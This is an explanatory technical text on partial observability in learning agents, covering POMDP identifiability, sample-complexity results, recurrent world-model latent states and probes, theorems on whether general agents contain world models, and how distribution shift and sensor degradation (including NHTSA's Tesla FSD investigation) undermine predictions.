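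A clock hand that turns at a constant speed has one dimension, its angle, so three readings should be enough to recover it. Suppose the sensor reports the tip's height relative to the centre. The height is the same at 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock, but shortly afterwards it is lower in the first case and higher in the second, so another reading distinguishes them. This fails if the readings come exactly half a turn apart, because each is then the negative of the one before and the later ones add no information. It also fails if the sensor reports the tip's distance from the horizontal line through the centre without saying whether the tip is above or below it. Those readings repeat every half turn, so no number of them can distinguish 3 o'clock from 9 o'clock.

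Takens' theorem guarantees only that a function from readings to states exists. The learner still has to find that function, and noise can make it useless in practice, as with the weak spring. If an agent acts on the system, the window has to include the agent's actions as well as the readings.

### The cost of planning and learning

A variable that can be recovered in principle may still take too much computation to recover in practice. Even with a complete and correct model, finding the best policy over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and nobody knows an efficient method for such problems.

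Learning the model can be hard in a different way, because it can take a very large number of attempts. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, describe a worst case that works like a combination lock. For example, a keypad might have a six-digit code and give no sign of progress until the last digit. The hidden state is whether all the digits so far were right. The learner can only try whole codes, of which there are a million, and each extra digit multiplies that number by ten. If the keypad clicked after every correct digit, 60 attempts would always be enough.

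Liu and colleagues therefore look for classes of problems in which the observations reveal enough for learning to take a number of samples that grows only polynomially:

- In a block MDP, each observation determines the state, so nothing that matters is really hidden.
- In a decodable POMDP, the last few observations and actions determine it. The ball with a position sensor is an example, since two readings give its direction.
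- In a weakly revealing POMDP, no single observation has to determine the state, but different mixtures of states must produce different frequencies of observations.

The third condition is a rank test for worlds with noisy observations. The matrix of observation probabilities, with one column per state, must have as many independent columns as there are states. Its smallest singular value, α, measures how far it is from failing the test. For the tiger, the columns are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85), and α is 0.7. If the agent heard the tiger correctly only 55 percent of the time, α would be 0.1, and at 50 percent it would be zero. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of samples has to grow as α shrinks.

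When there are more states than observations, a single observation can't meet the condition, but a sequence of m observations may. The number of samples needed can then grow exponentially with m, which is why the silent keypad remains hard. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) gives a similar guarantee for learners that use predictive state representations.

These guarantees cover the amount of data needed, not the computing time. Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps every model that explains the data nearly as well as the best one, picks the one that predicts the highest achievable reward, and follows that model's best policy. Searching through all those models would take impractically long for any sizeable problem, and Liu and colleagues say the same of every existing algorithm for large classes of POMDPs.

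Reading a sensor more than once in the same state can make a hard learning problem easier. Suppose a sensor outputs 0 or 1. In one world, the hidden state is equally likely to be A, which always gives 0, or C, which always gives 1. In another, the state is always B, which gives each output half the time. One reading per episode can't separate the two worlds, because both produce 0 and 1 equally often. But if the learner can read the sensor twice in the same state, the two readings differ half the time in B and never in A or C. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that such repeated readings, taken after an episode, make efficient learning possible whenever every state has its own distribution of observations. The paper's motivating examples include video games, where a player can reload a saved position.

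A learner may want an accurate model as well as a good policy, for instance to reuse the model for other goals. Without certain conditions, a model can fit the data very well and still have the wrong probabilities. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a model that fits almost as well as the true one must also have nearly the right transition and observation probabilities, apart from the names of the states. In the simpler case, with no more states than observations, the result requires that different mixtures of states produce different distributions of observations and remain different after any action. It also requires a behaviour policy that keeps visiting every state and has some chance of taking every action after every observation.

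### Worlds that the data cannot tell apart

*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives a small example. An agent stands at one end of a corridor and can wait or run to the far end. After either action, it sees a sign that points left or right. The agent may be in either of two worlds, "cue" or "blind", and in both the sign is random while it waits. If it waits once and then runs, the sign at the far end matches the one it saw while waiting in the cue world, but is random in the blind world.

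An agent that only ever waits sees a series of fair coin tosses in both worlds. Every possible log has the same probability in both, so under Bayes' rule the odds between them never change, however long the log is. From a single run, the agent can't distinguish this from learning slowly. The cue world has two hidden states after the first sign, one for each direction, and the waiting agent visits both equally often, so visiting every state is not enough to tell the worlds apart.

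The missing experiment is to wait once and then run. In the blind world, the two signs disagree half the time, and one disagreement rules out the cue world. Each agreement doubles the odds in favour of the cue world, so starting from even odds, ten agreements in a row make them 1,024 to 1.

A more practical example in the same paper is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it, believing that delays tend to persist. The records contain the route and many late deliveries, but no shipment sent just after one, so the planner can't use them to test this belief. The planner could test it by sending a shipment on the route right after a late delivery.

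Murjani and Patel's algorithm finds experiments that can distinguish two candidate models. It follows both models through every sequence of events that the behaviour policy allows, looking for a situation in which they predict different observations for an action the policy might take. If there is none, no amount of data from that policy can distinguish the models. The engineer can then add actions to the policy and rerun the search, which returns the shortest experiment that works. On 3,700 pairs of models, the algorithm's results agreed with a brute-force check of every history up to a fixed length.

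An agent that chooses each action for its immediate information gain can miss an experiment that takes more than one step. In the corridor, neither waiting nor running distinguishes the worlds on the first step, so both have an expected gain of zero. In one of the paper's four test problems, this one-step rule never found the right sequence of two different actions, and in another its success depended on the order in which the program listed the actions. Random exploration did about as well as planned experiments in these small problems, but it seldom completed the sequence in longer corridors, where the agent had to walk through up to eight rooms before the test that distinguishes the worlds. With 25 attempts at the greatest length, the evidence from planned experiments favored the right model by an average of 15 powers of ten, compared with 0.39 for random exploration.

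All of these environments were synthetic, with finitely many observations. The method also needs someone to write down both models, so, as with the second tiger, it cannot detect a third world that nobody has thought of.

An agent can't tell some worlds apart, whichever of its available actions it takes. If it can only wait and tap, for example, it can't distinguish the ball at 2 metres with an accurate sensor from the ball at 1 metre with a sensor offset of 1 metre. Shaw and colleagues construct two POMDPs that give the same probabilities for all observations under every sequence of actions, although their hidden states change in different ways. To tell such worlds apart, the agent would need a new sensor or an action that makes the hidden difference affect an existing one.

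### Actions that never vary

A log can be uninformative about actions even if the sensors miss nothing. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target temperature, and let a be the heater setting. Suppose that

next x = A × x + B × a,

and that a thermostat has always set the heater to a = −0.4x. The log then shows that x halves every hour. This fits A = 0.9 and B = 1, in which case the heater works. It also fits A = 0.5 and B = 0, where the room returns to the target by itself and the heater does nothing, and A = 0.1 and B = −1, where the heater cools the room. If the room is 2 degrees too cold and someone turns the heater off, the three models predict that an hour later it will be 1.8, 1 or 0.2 degrees too cold. The log fits all three perfectly, but one hour with the heater off would tell them apart.

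*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for models that first compress camera images into a few numbers and then predict how actions change those numbers. It assumes linear dynamics with normally distributed noise, and images that contain the full state. Under a further condition on how predictable the state is, training recovers the state, up to a rotation or reflection of its coordinates, and the effects of actions, provided the actions still vary when the state is fixed.

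A little random variation in the logger's actions is enough in principle but can leave large errors. If σ is the size of that variation, a model can have an error of δ on the logger's actions and δ/σ² on actions that vary freely with a standard deviation of 1. With a σ of 0.1, the second error is 100 times the first. The theorem shows only that the training objective permits errors this large, so not every trained model will have them. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, models trained without random variation predicted accurately on the logger's actions and badly on others. As the variation increased, plans made with the models ended closer to their goals.

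The problem is harder for a model trained on video without any record of the actions. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains, such a model averages over whatever people did in the videos, which limits its use for planning. Later training on a smaller set of recordings with actions may supply the missing information.

Experiments alone cannot always distinguish between models either. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples of two POMDPs that make the same predictions for every intervention but different predictions for passively recorded data. This is the reverse of the case of the two forests that produced the same log. An agent that had learned the effects of all its own actions might therefore still be unable to predict what another agent in the same surroundings would do.

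### Conclusions that hold in every possible world

Evidence can settle some questions even when it fits several possible worlds. In the example of the ball and the sensor with an offset, the ball has the same velocity in every world that fits the readings, although its position differs. *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as true if it holds in every complete world compatible with the observations, false if it holds in none, and non-identifiable if it holds in some but not others.

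Suppose a photograph of a table shows two cups and a large box that hides part of the surface. "There are at least two cups" is true, "there is at most one cup" is false, and "there are exactly two cups" is non-identifiable, because there may be another behind the box. If the hidden strip is wide enough for a pen but too narrow for a laptop, the same photograph may determine the number of laptops but not the number of pens. Another photograph can only rule out possibilities. It may show that there are exactly two cups, or it may rule out nothing if it shows the same part of the table.

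The additional evidence may also come from later events. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) considers a robot whose gripper is outside the camera's view when it picks up a block. The image at that moment doesn't show whether the robot is holding the block, but earlier images, the robot's other actions and a description of the final state may leave only one possibility. A learner that studies the complete recording afterwards can use all of this evidence, but a robot deciding what to do next has only the recording up to that point.

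To train and test models on such judgments, Wang and colleagues rendered scenes of tables in simulated rooms. From 240 scenes they built 4,800 groups of three versions that look identical from one camera but contain different hidden objects. Because of these differences, the image from that camera can't settle the question in any group. But if three versions agreed on an answer, that wouldn't prove the image was sufficient, since other possible versions could have a different answer. One extra view was enough to rule out two of the three versions in 92.5 percent of cases.

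The WorldFlow model learned from these versions and from 1.2 million questions and answers. It answered 64.34 percent of 5,000 test questions exactly right, compared with 39.46 percent for the same base model trained only on the questions and answers. It scored 50.43 percent on the 3,000 questions about rooms absent from its training data, which implies about 85 percent on the 2,000 questions about familiar rooms.

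## What learned internal states keep and drop

Two position readings are enough to work out the ball's direction, but a network that receives both may not store it. A trained agent carries information from one step to the next in a latent state, a list of numbers that it computes from its inputs. Training, rather than the agent's designers, determines what these numbers represent, so the latent state can lack a variable that could be worked out from past inputs.

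### Three causes of an inadequate state

Suppose a camera films the ball. An encoder, the part of the network that reads images, turns each one into a short list of numbers. A recurrent network then combines this list with the previous latent state to produce the new one. If the latent state does not contain the ball's direction, there are three possible causes:

- The observations lacked the information. For example, a screen may have hidden the ball the whole time.
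- The encoder compressed it away. The ball may cover so few pixels that the encoder gives the same output wherever it is.
- The network did not integrate the history. The encoder may output every position correctly while the latent state keeps only the latest.

In a simulator, engineers can look up the true direction, so they can separate these causes by training three extra models to predict it from different inputs.

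| Cause | Prediction from all images and actions | Prediction from all encoder outputs and actions | Prediction from the latent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information missing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Encoder compressed it away | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| History not integrated | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

As with the earlier test for discarded data, a failure is weaker evidence than a success. The strongest evidence of missing information is a pair of runs with identical images and actions but different directions. When integration is poor, predictions from the latent state are typically accurate just after an informative image and get worse with each further step. The phone-screen models of StateAliasBench had an integration problem, since the raw history contained the information they needed.

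The overall prediction loss can't replace these tests. Smolyanskiy (2026) trained a latent world model on LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The model's loss on fresh data and its error over several steps kept falling long after the performance of an agent that planned with it had collapsed.

### How a recurrent state-space model forms its state

The Dreamer family of agents, which includes the DreamerV3 of the Atari tests, uses a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, describe four parts that train together. They run in this order at each step:

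1. The transition model takes the previous latent state and action and outputs a probability distribution over the new latent state. This forecast, called the prior, does not use the new image.
2. The representation model takes the same inputs plus the new image and outputs a revised distribution, called the posterior.
3. The program draws a sample from the posterior, which becomes the new latent state.
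4. The observation model reconstructs the image from the latent state, and the reward model predicts the reward.

The first two steps are a learned version of the belief update. They also predict and then correct, but they aren't guaranteed to produce the right probabilities. The latent state often has a deterministic part that carries the memory and a smaller random part. When the agent plans, it runs only the transition and reward models, because it has no images of the futures it imagines.

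The training objective is a sum of three terms:

loss = image error + reward error + D(posterior ‖ prior)

The image error trains the network to keep whatever is visible now, and the reward error trains it to keep whatever predicts the present reward. Neither trains it to store the ball's direction, since a ball at 2 metres looks the same whichever way it is rolling. The divergence does. Suppose the posterior always contains the correct position. If the network doesn't store the direction, the prior can only give each of the two possible next positions a probability of 1/2, so the divergence is 1 bit per step. Storing the direction reduces it to zero.

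However, the network can also reduce the divergence by storing less, because there is then less to forecast. Suppose a white ball appears at random in one of two places on a black background, so that memory can't help predict where. Storing the place adds 1 bit of divergence. If the image error is the log loss for pixels with normally distributed noise of variance 1, a network that hasn't stored the place does best by predicting grey in both places. This adds 0.72 bits of image error for a ball of two pixels and 1.44 bits for a ball of four. The network therefore drops the smaller ball's place and keeps the larger one's, even if the smaller ball matters more to the task, unless dropping it adds enough reward error to make up the difference.

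Two common adjustments make this less likely. "Free bits" penalizes the divergence only above a set threshold, so the network can store that much information without penalty. "KL balancing" separately weights the two ways of reducing the divergence. Islam and Huber put 80 percent of the weight on making the prior match the posterior, which improves the forecasts, and 20 percent on making the posterior match the prior, which can discard information.

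Some variables don't affect what the sensors record until long after they are set. A word on a phone's clipboard affects no image until the user pastes it. At that step, the divergence is large unless the latent state has held the word since the user copied it. But networks usually train on excerpts of a recording, and if copying and pasting never fall within the same excerpt, no term in the loss rewards the network for holding the word.

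Recurrence is one way for a model to retain information about past inputs. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also lists models that keep a sequence of past inputs, retrieve old records from an external store, or attach memories to places. It treats all of them as approximations to the belief state, limited by capacity and data.

### Hiding pixels on purpose

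In many standard control tasks, a single image shows nearly everything. Islam and Huber argue that the posterior then relies on the current image, and that the transition model, which planning depends on, gets too little training. To fix this, they hide part of each training image. At every step, the program draws a visibility level between 0 and 1, masks pixels at random to match, and gives the encoder the masked image with a map of the visible pixels. The image error covers only the visible pixels. During testing, the encoder receives the whole image.

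Islam and Huber tested this on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The agent chose its actions by comparing imagined futures. With masking, it learned faster and scored higher when controlling a running cheetah, a reaching arm and a walking figure. Masking made almost no difference when the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart. Islam and Huber suggest that this task was already partially observable, because the pole can leave the camera's view.

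The size of the masked blocks had little effect. Visibility levels averaging 0.5 gave better results than levels averaging 0.2 or 0.8, which Islam and Huber attribute to the wider variety of levels in that setting. But the average changed along with the variety, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The comparison model also lacked latent overshooting, which trains the original RSSM to forecast several steps ahead. Including it might have narrowed the gap. Islam and Huber also infer better forecasts from better scores, but masking may have improved the scores in some other way, for instance by preventing the encoder from memorising its training images.

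### Learning beliefs with access to the true state

No term in the RSSM's objective guarantees that the latent state is a sufficient summary of the history. Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2024), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, offer a guarantee at the price of an assumption, that the learner can read the true state during training. This is realistic in a simulator, or in a laboratory with extra sensors. Three parts then learn in turn:

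- A world model learns how a compressed version of the state changes and which observations it produces.
- A belief network takes the old belief, the action and the new observation, and outputs a new belief. Its target is the result of the exact belief update under the learned world model.
- A policy learns to act on the belief.

The belief network is needed because the exact update sums over all latent states, which takes too long. The network is trained to keep its belief a small Wasserstein distance from the exact one, meaning the least total distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the exact belief puts the ball at 2 metres and the network puts it at 2.1, the Wasserstein distance is 0.1, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. The network can also represent beliefs with several peaks, for instance when a ball last seen at 2 metres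 may now be at 1 or 3.

Avalos and colleagues prove limits on how much the values computed from these beliefs can differ from the true values. The limits depend on the errors of the world model and the belief network, averaged over the histories that the current policy produces. These errors may therefore be larger for a policy that visits new situations.

Because this policy has only beliefs to act on, it can learn to look for information, unlike a student that copies an informed robot teacher. But the method can't supply information the sensors lack, such as the ball's true position when the sensor has an unknown offset.

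### What a probe shows

Researchers often test whether a latent state contains a variable by training a probe, a small model that predicts the variable from the latent state, while keeping the network fixed. If the probe succeeds, the latent state contains the information in a form the probe can extract, at least for data like its training data. The information may have been just as easy to extract from the network's input.

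*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network that tracks wear in jet engines and whose internal representation distinguishes the engines' operating conditions. But the labels for these conditions came from grouping values of three of the network's own inputs, and a linear probe on the raw input identifies 92.9 percent of them correctly, compared with 30.1 percent for always choosing the most common label. The paper calls this "preservation rather than discovery". Interpreting a probe's score on the internal representation therefore requires comparing it with a probe's score on the raw input.

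The information may also be present without the world model using it correctly. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, require two things of an interpretable model. There must be a mapping v from latent states z to physical states, which is what a probe looks for, and the model's predictions must agree with the physics:

v(model step from z) = physical step from v(z).

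Suppose a probe reads "2 metres, moving right" from the latent state. The agent waits, and the probe reads "1 metre" from the model's predicted next state. The latent state contained the direction, but the transition model did not use it properly. Probing only the present state would miss this error, which shows up when the model is run forward and its predictions are probed. To test whether the policy uses the direction, one can change the stored value and see whether the agent's actions change.

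A latent state can contain information that a probe fails to find. Suppose two numbers in the latent state are each +1 or −1, equally often and independently, and the ball's direction is their product. A linear probe does no better than chance, although multiplying the numbers always gives the correct direction. Peper and colleagues note that networks tend to spread each feature over many latent variables, so inspecting the variables one at a time can miss it too.

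A probe can also succeed by reading a proxy for the variable it is meant to detect. If all the engines wear at the same rate, a probe for wear may be reading the engine's age, and it would fail on an engine that had worn faster after flying through volcanic ash.

### Reward or prediction

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a 2026 study, probed encoders in TurboSens, a jet engine simulator that exposes the true state. That state consists of wear, which builds up slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that hides the wear from the sensors until the agent's maintenance clears the layer. The agent receives noisy sensor readings under several operating conditions.

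The researchers compared two ways of training the encoder. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, trained it through reward alone. JEPA, which uses no reward, trained it to predict its own encodings of withheld parts of the data. The PPO encoder tracked fouling, which the policy has to react to, and discarded the underlying wear. The JEPA encoder recovered wear better but barely responded to fouling.

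The engine's sensors carried information about both wear and fouling, since the JEPA encoder recovered wear and the PPO encoder recovered fouling. Missing information therefore does not explain why each encoder failed to recover the other variable. Why prediction favours wear is less clear, but it may be because slow wear is easy to forecast, whereas fouling disappears whenever the agent chooses to clean the engine.

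The study then trained an encoder with JEPA, froze it and trained a policy on top with PPO. This policy did as well on the default reward as one trained with PPO throughout, and the encoder kept more information about wear. This is slightly puzzling because a policy that depends on fouling could not do well if the encoder had lost all information about it. Either the encoder kept some of that information, or the policy could do well without it, for example by cleaning at regular intervals.

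An encoder trained on one reward may be inadequate for another. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. If the engine's operator later penalized breakdowns caused by wear, a policy built on the PPO encoder would lack the variable it needed.

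### When different futures end up close together

Predictive training can also merge futures that require different actions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, call this counterfactual collapse. A model predicts the results of two action sequences from the same history and gives them nearly the same latent state, although their real outcomes differ. For example, a robot may try to push an object behind a screen. The camera images are almost the same whether it hits or misses the object, but only a hit makes the object reachable later.

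Their measure of this problem, counterfactual separability, is the probability that two imagined futures with different real outcomes lie farther apart in latent space than two with the same outcome. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

In the Occluded Push test, a robot arm has to push a partly hidden object to a goal. In the Aliased Maze test, different corridors look nearly identical. The table gives the success rate in percent, followed by separability. Each result is an average over five training runs, with 100 test episodes.

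| World model | Occluded Push | Aliased Maze |
|---|---|---|
| RSSM trained mainly to reconstruct images | 47.8 / 0.61 | 52.4 / 0.58 |
| RSSM with reward and value prediction | 55.6 / 0.66 | 58.1 / 0.63 |
| RSSM with a general contrastive objective | 58.4 / 0.70 | 61.5 / 0.68 |
| Dreamer-style | 62.9 / 0.69 | 65.7 / 0.67 |
| TD-MPC-style, without image reconstruction | 65.1 / 0.71 | 67.3 / 0.70 |
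| Zhou and Zhang's model | 74.6 / 0.84 | 78.9 / 0.86 |

The image-trained RSSM barely separates the futures. Predicting reward helps only a little, which Zhou and Zhang attribute to reward being sparse and often arriving long after the futures have diverged. Their model adds a contrastive objective that pulls imagined futures with the same outcome together and pushes those with different outcomes apart. The objective focuses on hard cases, such as futures that look alike but end differently. Without those look-alike pairs, success fell to 67.5 percent on Occluded Push and 69.1 percent in the maze.

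Zhou and Zhang also examined the failures in a third test, a kitchen task in which early actions can silently make later ones impossible. The planner caused 18.4 percent of failures with the TD-MPC-style model, and 9.7 percent with their model, by choosing a future with a high predicted value but a low real one. When they made the maze's corridors even harder to tell apart, their model succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the TD-MPC-style model and 38 percent for the image-trained RSSM.

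These results are good evidence that image prediction alone is a poor guide to what planning needs, but weaker evidence for the proposed remedy. Zhou and Zhang trained their model on the true outcomes, such as the hidden object's position or the agent's cell in the maze. None of the comparison models received these labels, so, as they acknowledge, the gain may come partly from the extra information rather than from the way the objective uses it. Their model also took about 24 hours to train, twice as long as the others.

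Across the five comparison models, separability correlated with success at 0.94 on Occluded Push and 0.95 in the maze. With so few models, the usual 95 percent interval for the 0.94 correlation runs from about 0.34 to almost 1. Separability could still be a useful check before a planner relies on a world model, if someone can supply the outcome labels.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

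The PPO encoder in TurboSens could drop the engine's wear because its one task did not require it. An agent that has to achieve many different goals has less freedom. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently general agent must have learned how its environment changes, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. Their theorem has four premises:

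- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent observes the full state and does not choose its actions at random.
- Goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, such as "get the ball to 3 metres, then tap it", or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

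The theorem recovers a model, the transition function T, written here as P(s′ | s, a), where s′ is the next state. Richens and colleagues recover it by giving the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose we want to know how often a tap reverses a right-moving ball at 2 metres, on a track with walls that keep the ball coming back. We tell the agent that if it waits first, at most 8 of the next 10 such taps must succeed, and if it taps first, more than 8 must succeed. The true success rate is 0.9, so the probability of more than 8 successes is 0.74, and an ideal agent taps first. If we raise the threshold from 8 to 9, the probability of exceeding it falls to 0.35, and the agent waits first. From this switch, we can estimate that the success rate is about 9 in 10.

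For n greater than 1, the error in each recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For goals with up to 101 sub-goals and a δ of 0.1, the tap's success rate is therefore correct to within 0.045. But if a transition has a probability of 0.001, the same agent's error can be up to 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so the agent need not know that the transition can happen. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain a world model. Even if it chooses perfectly, its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

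Here "contain" means only that someone who asks the agent enough questions can work out the transition probabilities from its choices. The theorem does not show that the agent simulates its environment before acting, or that a probe would find the probabilities in its latent state.

The second premise excludes the situations that matter most here, in which the agent can't see the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both parts of that premise. An agent that may act at random must have a δ below 1/2, because one that tosses a coin between two bets always gets at least half the best success rate without knowing anything. The guarantee is also looser. With 101 sub-goals and a δ of 0.1, the limit on the error in the tap's success rate rises from 0.045 to about 0.085.

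Cifuentes shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that see the state and choose without randomness. A perfect agent would rather bet on 21 successful taps in a row (probability 0.109) than on one failure (0.1), but would rather bet on one failure than on 22 successes in a row (0.098). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the success rate is between 0.897 and 0.901.

Under partial observability, the theorem applies even if every state produces the same observation, so that the agent never knows which state it is in. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that acts at random will sooner or later tap a right-moving ball at 2 metres ten times, whether or not it notices, and each of those taps succeeds with probability 0.9. Acting at random is therefore as good as any other plan after the first action, which places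 the bet and is the only choice that requires knowledge.

Such an agent knows the transition function T, which describes how the world changes, but has no informative belief about the world's current state. It can even achieve a goal without knowing it has. It also couldn't have learned the tap's success rate from its observations, which would be the same whatever the rate was. Someone would have had to build the rate in, or reward the agent during training according to the true outcome. The theorem assumes this competence and doesn't cover how an agent could acquire it.

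Cifuentes points out that the conclusion fails if the goals refer to observations instead. An agent that always gets the same observation can then achieve every achievable goal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the theorem, because acting at random would no longer be the best plan. It is still an open problem which transitions can be recovered from an agent whose goals concern only its observations.

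Showing that an agent keeps track of its situation requires a different argument. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that good average performance under partial observability requires belief-like memory. His proof also turns predictions into bets. Suppose the sensor shows a ball at 2 metres and the agent has to bet on where it will be a second later. If balls come from both sides equally often, an agent that ignores the earlier reading wins half the time. An agent that wins 90 percent of its bets must respond differently to a ball that was at 1 metre and one that was at 3, so its memory must distinguish the two histories. An agent can still perform well without distinguishing histories that lead to almost the same odds.

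## Changed conditions and failing sensors

A model that does well under one set of conditions can fail under another even if the rules of the world stay the same. Let x be what the model observes, u an omitted variable and y the outcome. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, u) × p(u | x),

where the sum runs over the values of u. A model without u can learn only the left-hand side. On the right, the first factor describes how the world works, and the second describes how often each value of u went with x in the data. The model is therefore accurate only while p(u | x) stays as it was. An earlier section covered changes that come from a new policy. Here the policy stays the same, and the surroundings or the sensors change.

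Suppose a car's software uses a camera to predict whether the car could stop within 50 metres. Some roads look shiny because they are either wet or icy, and the camera can't tell which. The car stops in time on 99 percent of wet roads and 5 percent of icy ones. The training data come from a coastal town where 2 percent of shiny roads are icy, so

p(stops | shiny) = 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.971.

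The model predicts that the car will stop on shiny roads, and it is right 97.1 percent of the time on fresh recordings from the same town. With 10,000 such recordings, the typical error in that figure is below 0.2 percentage points, so the test looks conclusive. But in a mountain town where 80 percent of shiny roads are icy, the probability of stopping is

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.238,

and the same prediction is right only 23.8 percent of the time. The log loss rises from 0.19 to 3.91 bits, far worse than the 1 bit for a model that always gives both outcomes a probability of one half.

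The car and the physics are the same in both towns. A model with a sensor that distinguished ice from water would be right on 98.9 percent of shiny roads on the coast and 95.8 percent in the mountains, without retraining.

### What can change

By Bayes' rule, p(u | x) is proportional to p(u) × p(x | u), so it changes if the hidden variable becomes more or less common, as ice does between the coast and the mountains. The shiny roads may look the same in both towns, so no check on the images would reveal the problem, but a record of outcomes would reveal it quickly. On 20 shiny roads, the model predicts an average of about 0.6 failures to stop, but in the mountains there are about 15. Engineers who know how the car behaves on ice and on water can then correct the model by putting the new share of icy roads into the formula. They can know how the car behaves on each only if somebody has recorded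 the ice separately.

A proxy can also stop tracking the hidden variable. Suppose that in a third town half the shiny roads are icy, and that snow lies on the verge beside 95 percent of the icy roads and 5 percent of the wet ones. A model trained there uses the snow as a proxy for ice and is right 92.3 percent of the time. The council then starts clearing the verges. Ice is as common as before, but the images no longer show any snow, so for every shiny road the model predicts with 94 percent confidence that the car will stop, and it is right 52 percent of the time. A check on the images would show that the snow had gone, but the snow would also disappear in a mild spring, when there is no ice and the model's prediction is correct.

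Finally, the sensor itself can degrade, which changes the observation function O. Ice was missing from the model's input from the start, but a degraded sensor can lose variables that it used to record. For example, suppose there is another car within 100 metres ahead 10 percent of the time, and in clear conditions the software misses one such car in 1,000. When it detects nothing, the probability that a car is there after all is

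0.1 × 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9),

or about 1 in 9,000. If low sun makes it miss half the cars, the same calculation gives 1 in 19. An empty road and a road with an invisible car on it have become aliased. Software that doesn't know about the glare will go on treating the risk as 1 in 9,000.

### Confidence and agreement

A model calculates its confidence from its input. The image of a shiny road is the same in both towns, so the model is 97 percent confident in both. That figure is correct for the coast, but nothing in the image can lower it in the mountains. If a damaged image is unlike anything in the training data, the model's confidence may or may not fall, because training does little to constrain its output for such images.

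Engineers sometimes train several models separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Such a group is called an ensemble. Each member's prediction can be written as

prediction = true probability + shared error + individual error.

Averaging five ensemble members divides the variance of their individual errors by five if those errors are independent, but it doesn't reduce the error they share. Disagreement between members measures only the individual errors. Members trained on the same coastal images all lack the same variable, so in the mountains they share an error of 0.971 − 0.238, or 73 percentage points. Five members might predict 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98 there. More coastal data would bring their predictions closer together without correcting the shared error.

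Members of an ensemble tend to disagree when their training data do not determine the answer. An image unlike any in the data can make them disagree, although members with similar designs may extrapolate similarly and still agree. Members can also disagree because they have learned different proxies. If both snow and gritting lorries accompanied ice in the training data, one member may depend on the snow and another on the lorries, and they will give different answers once the council clears the snow from the verges.

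Engineers can also create useful disagreement by giving the members different data or different sensors. A model trained in the mountains would give a shiny road a probability of 0.24, while the coastal model would give it 0.97. Engineers could tell from this conflict that something was missing from the images, but not which model was right.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation concerning sensor degradation in Tesla's cars on public roads. It covers Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that controls the car while a human driver supervises. FSD senses the road only with cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where visibility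 was reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the car killed a pedestrian.

In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system, meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses to the regulator revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

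A late warning can be almost as bad as none. At 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes another 56 metres, for a total of 101. An alert 60 metres from a stationary car is too late for even an attentive driver to stop in time.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. NHTSA's concerns cover both the original detector and the updated one.

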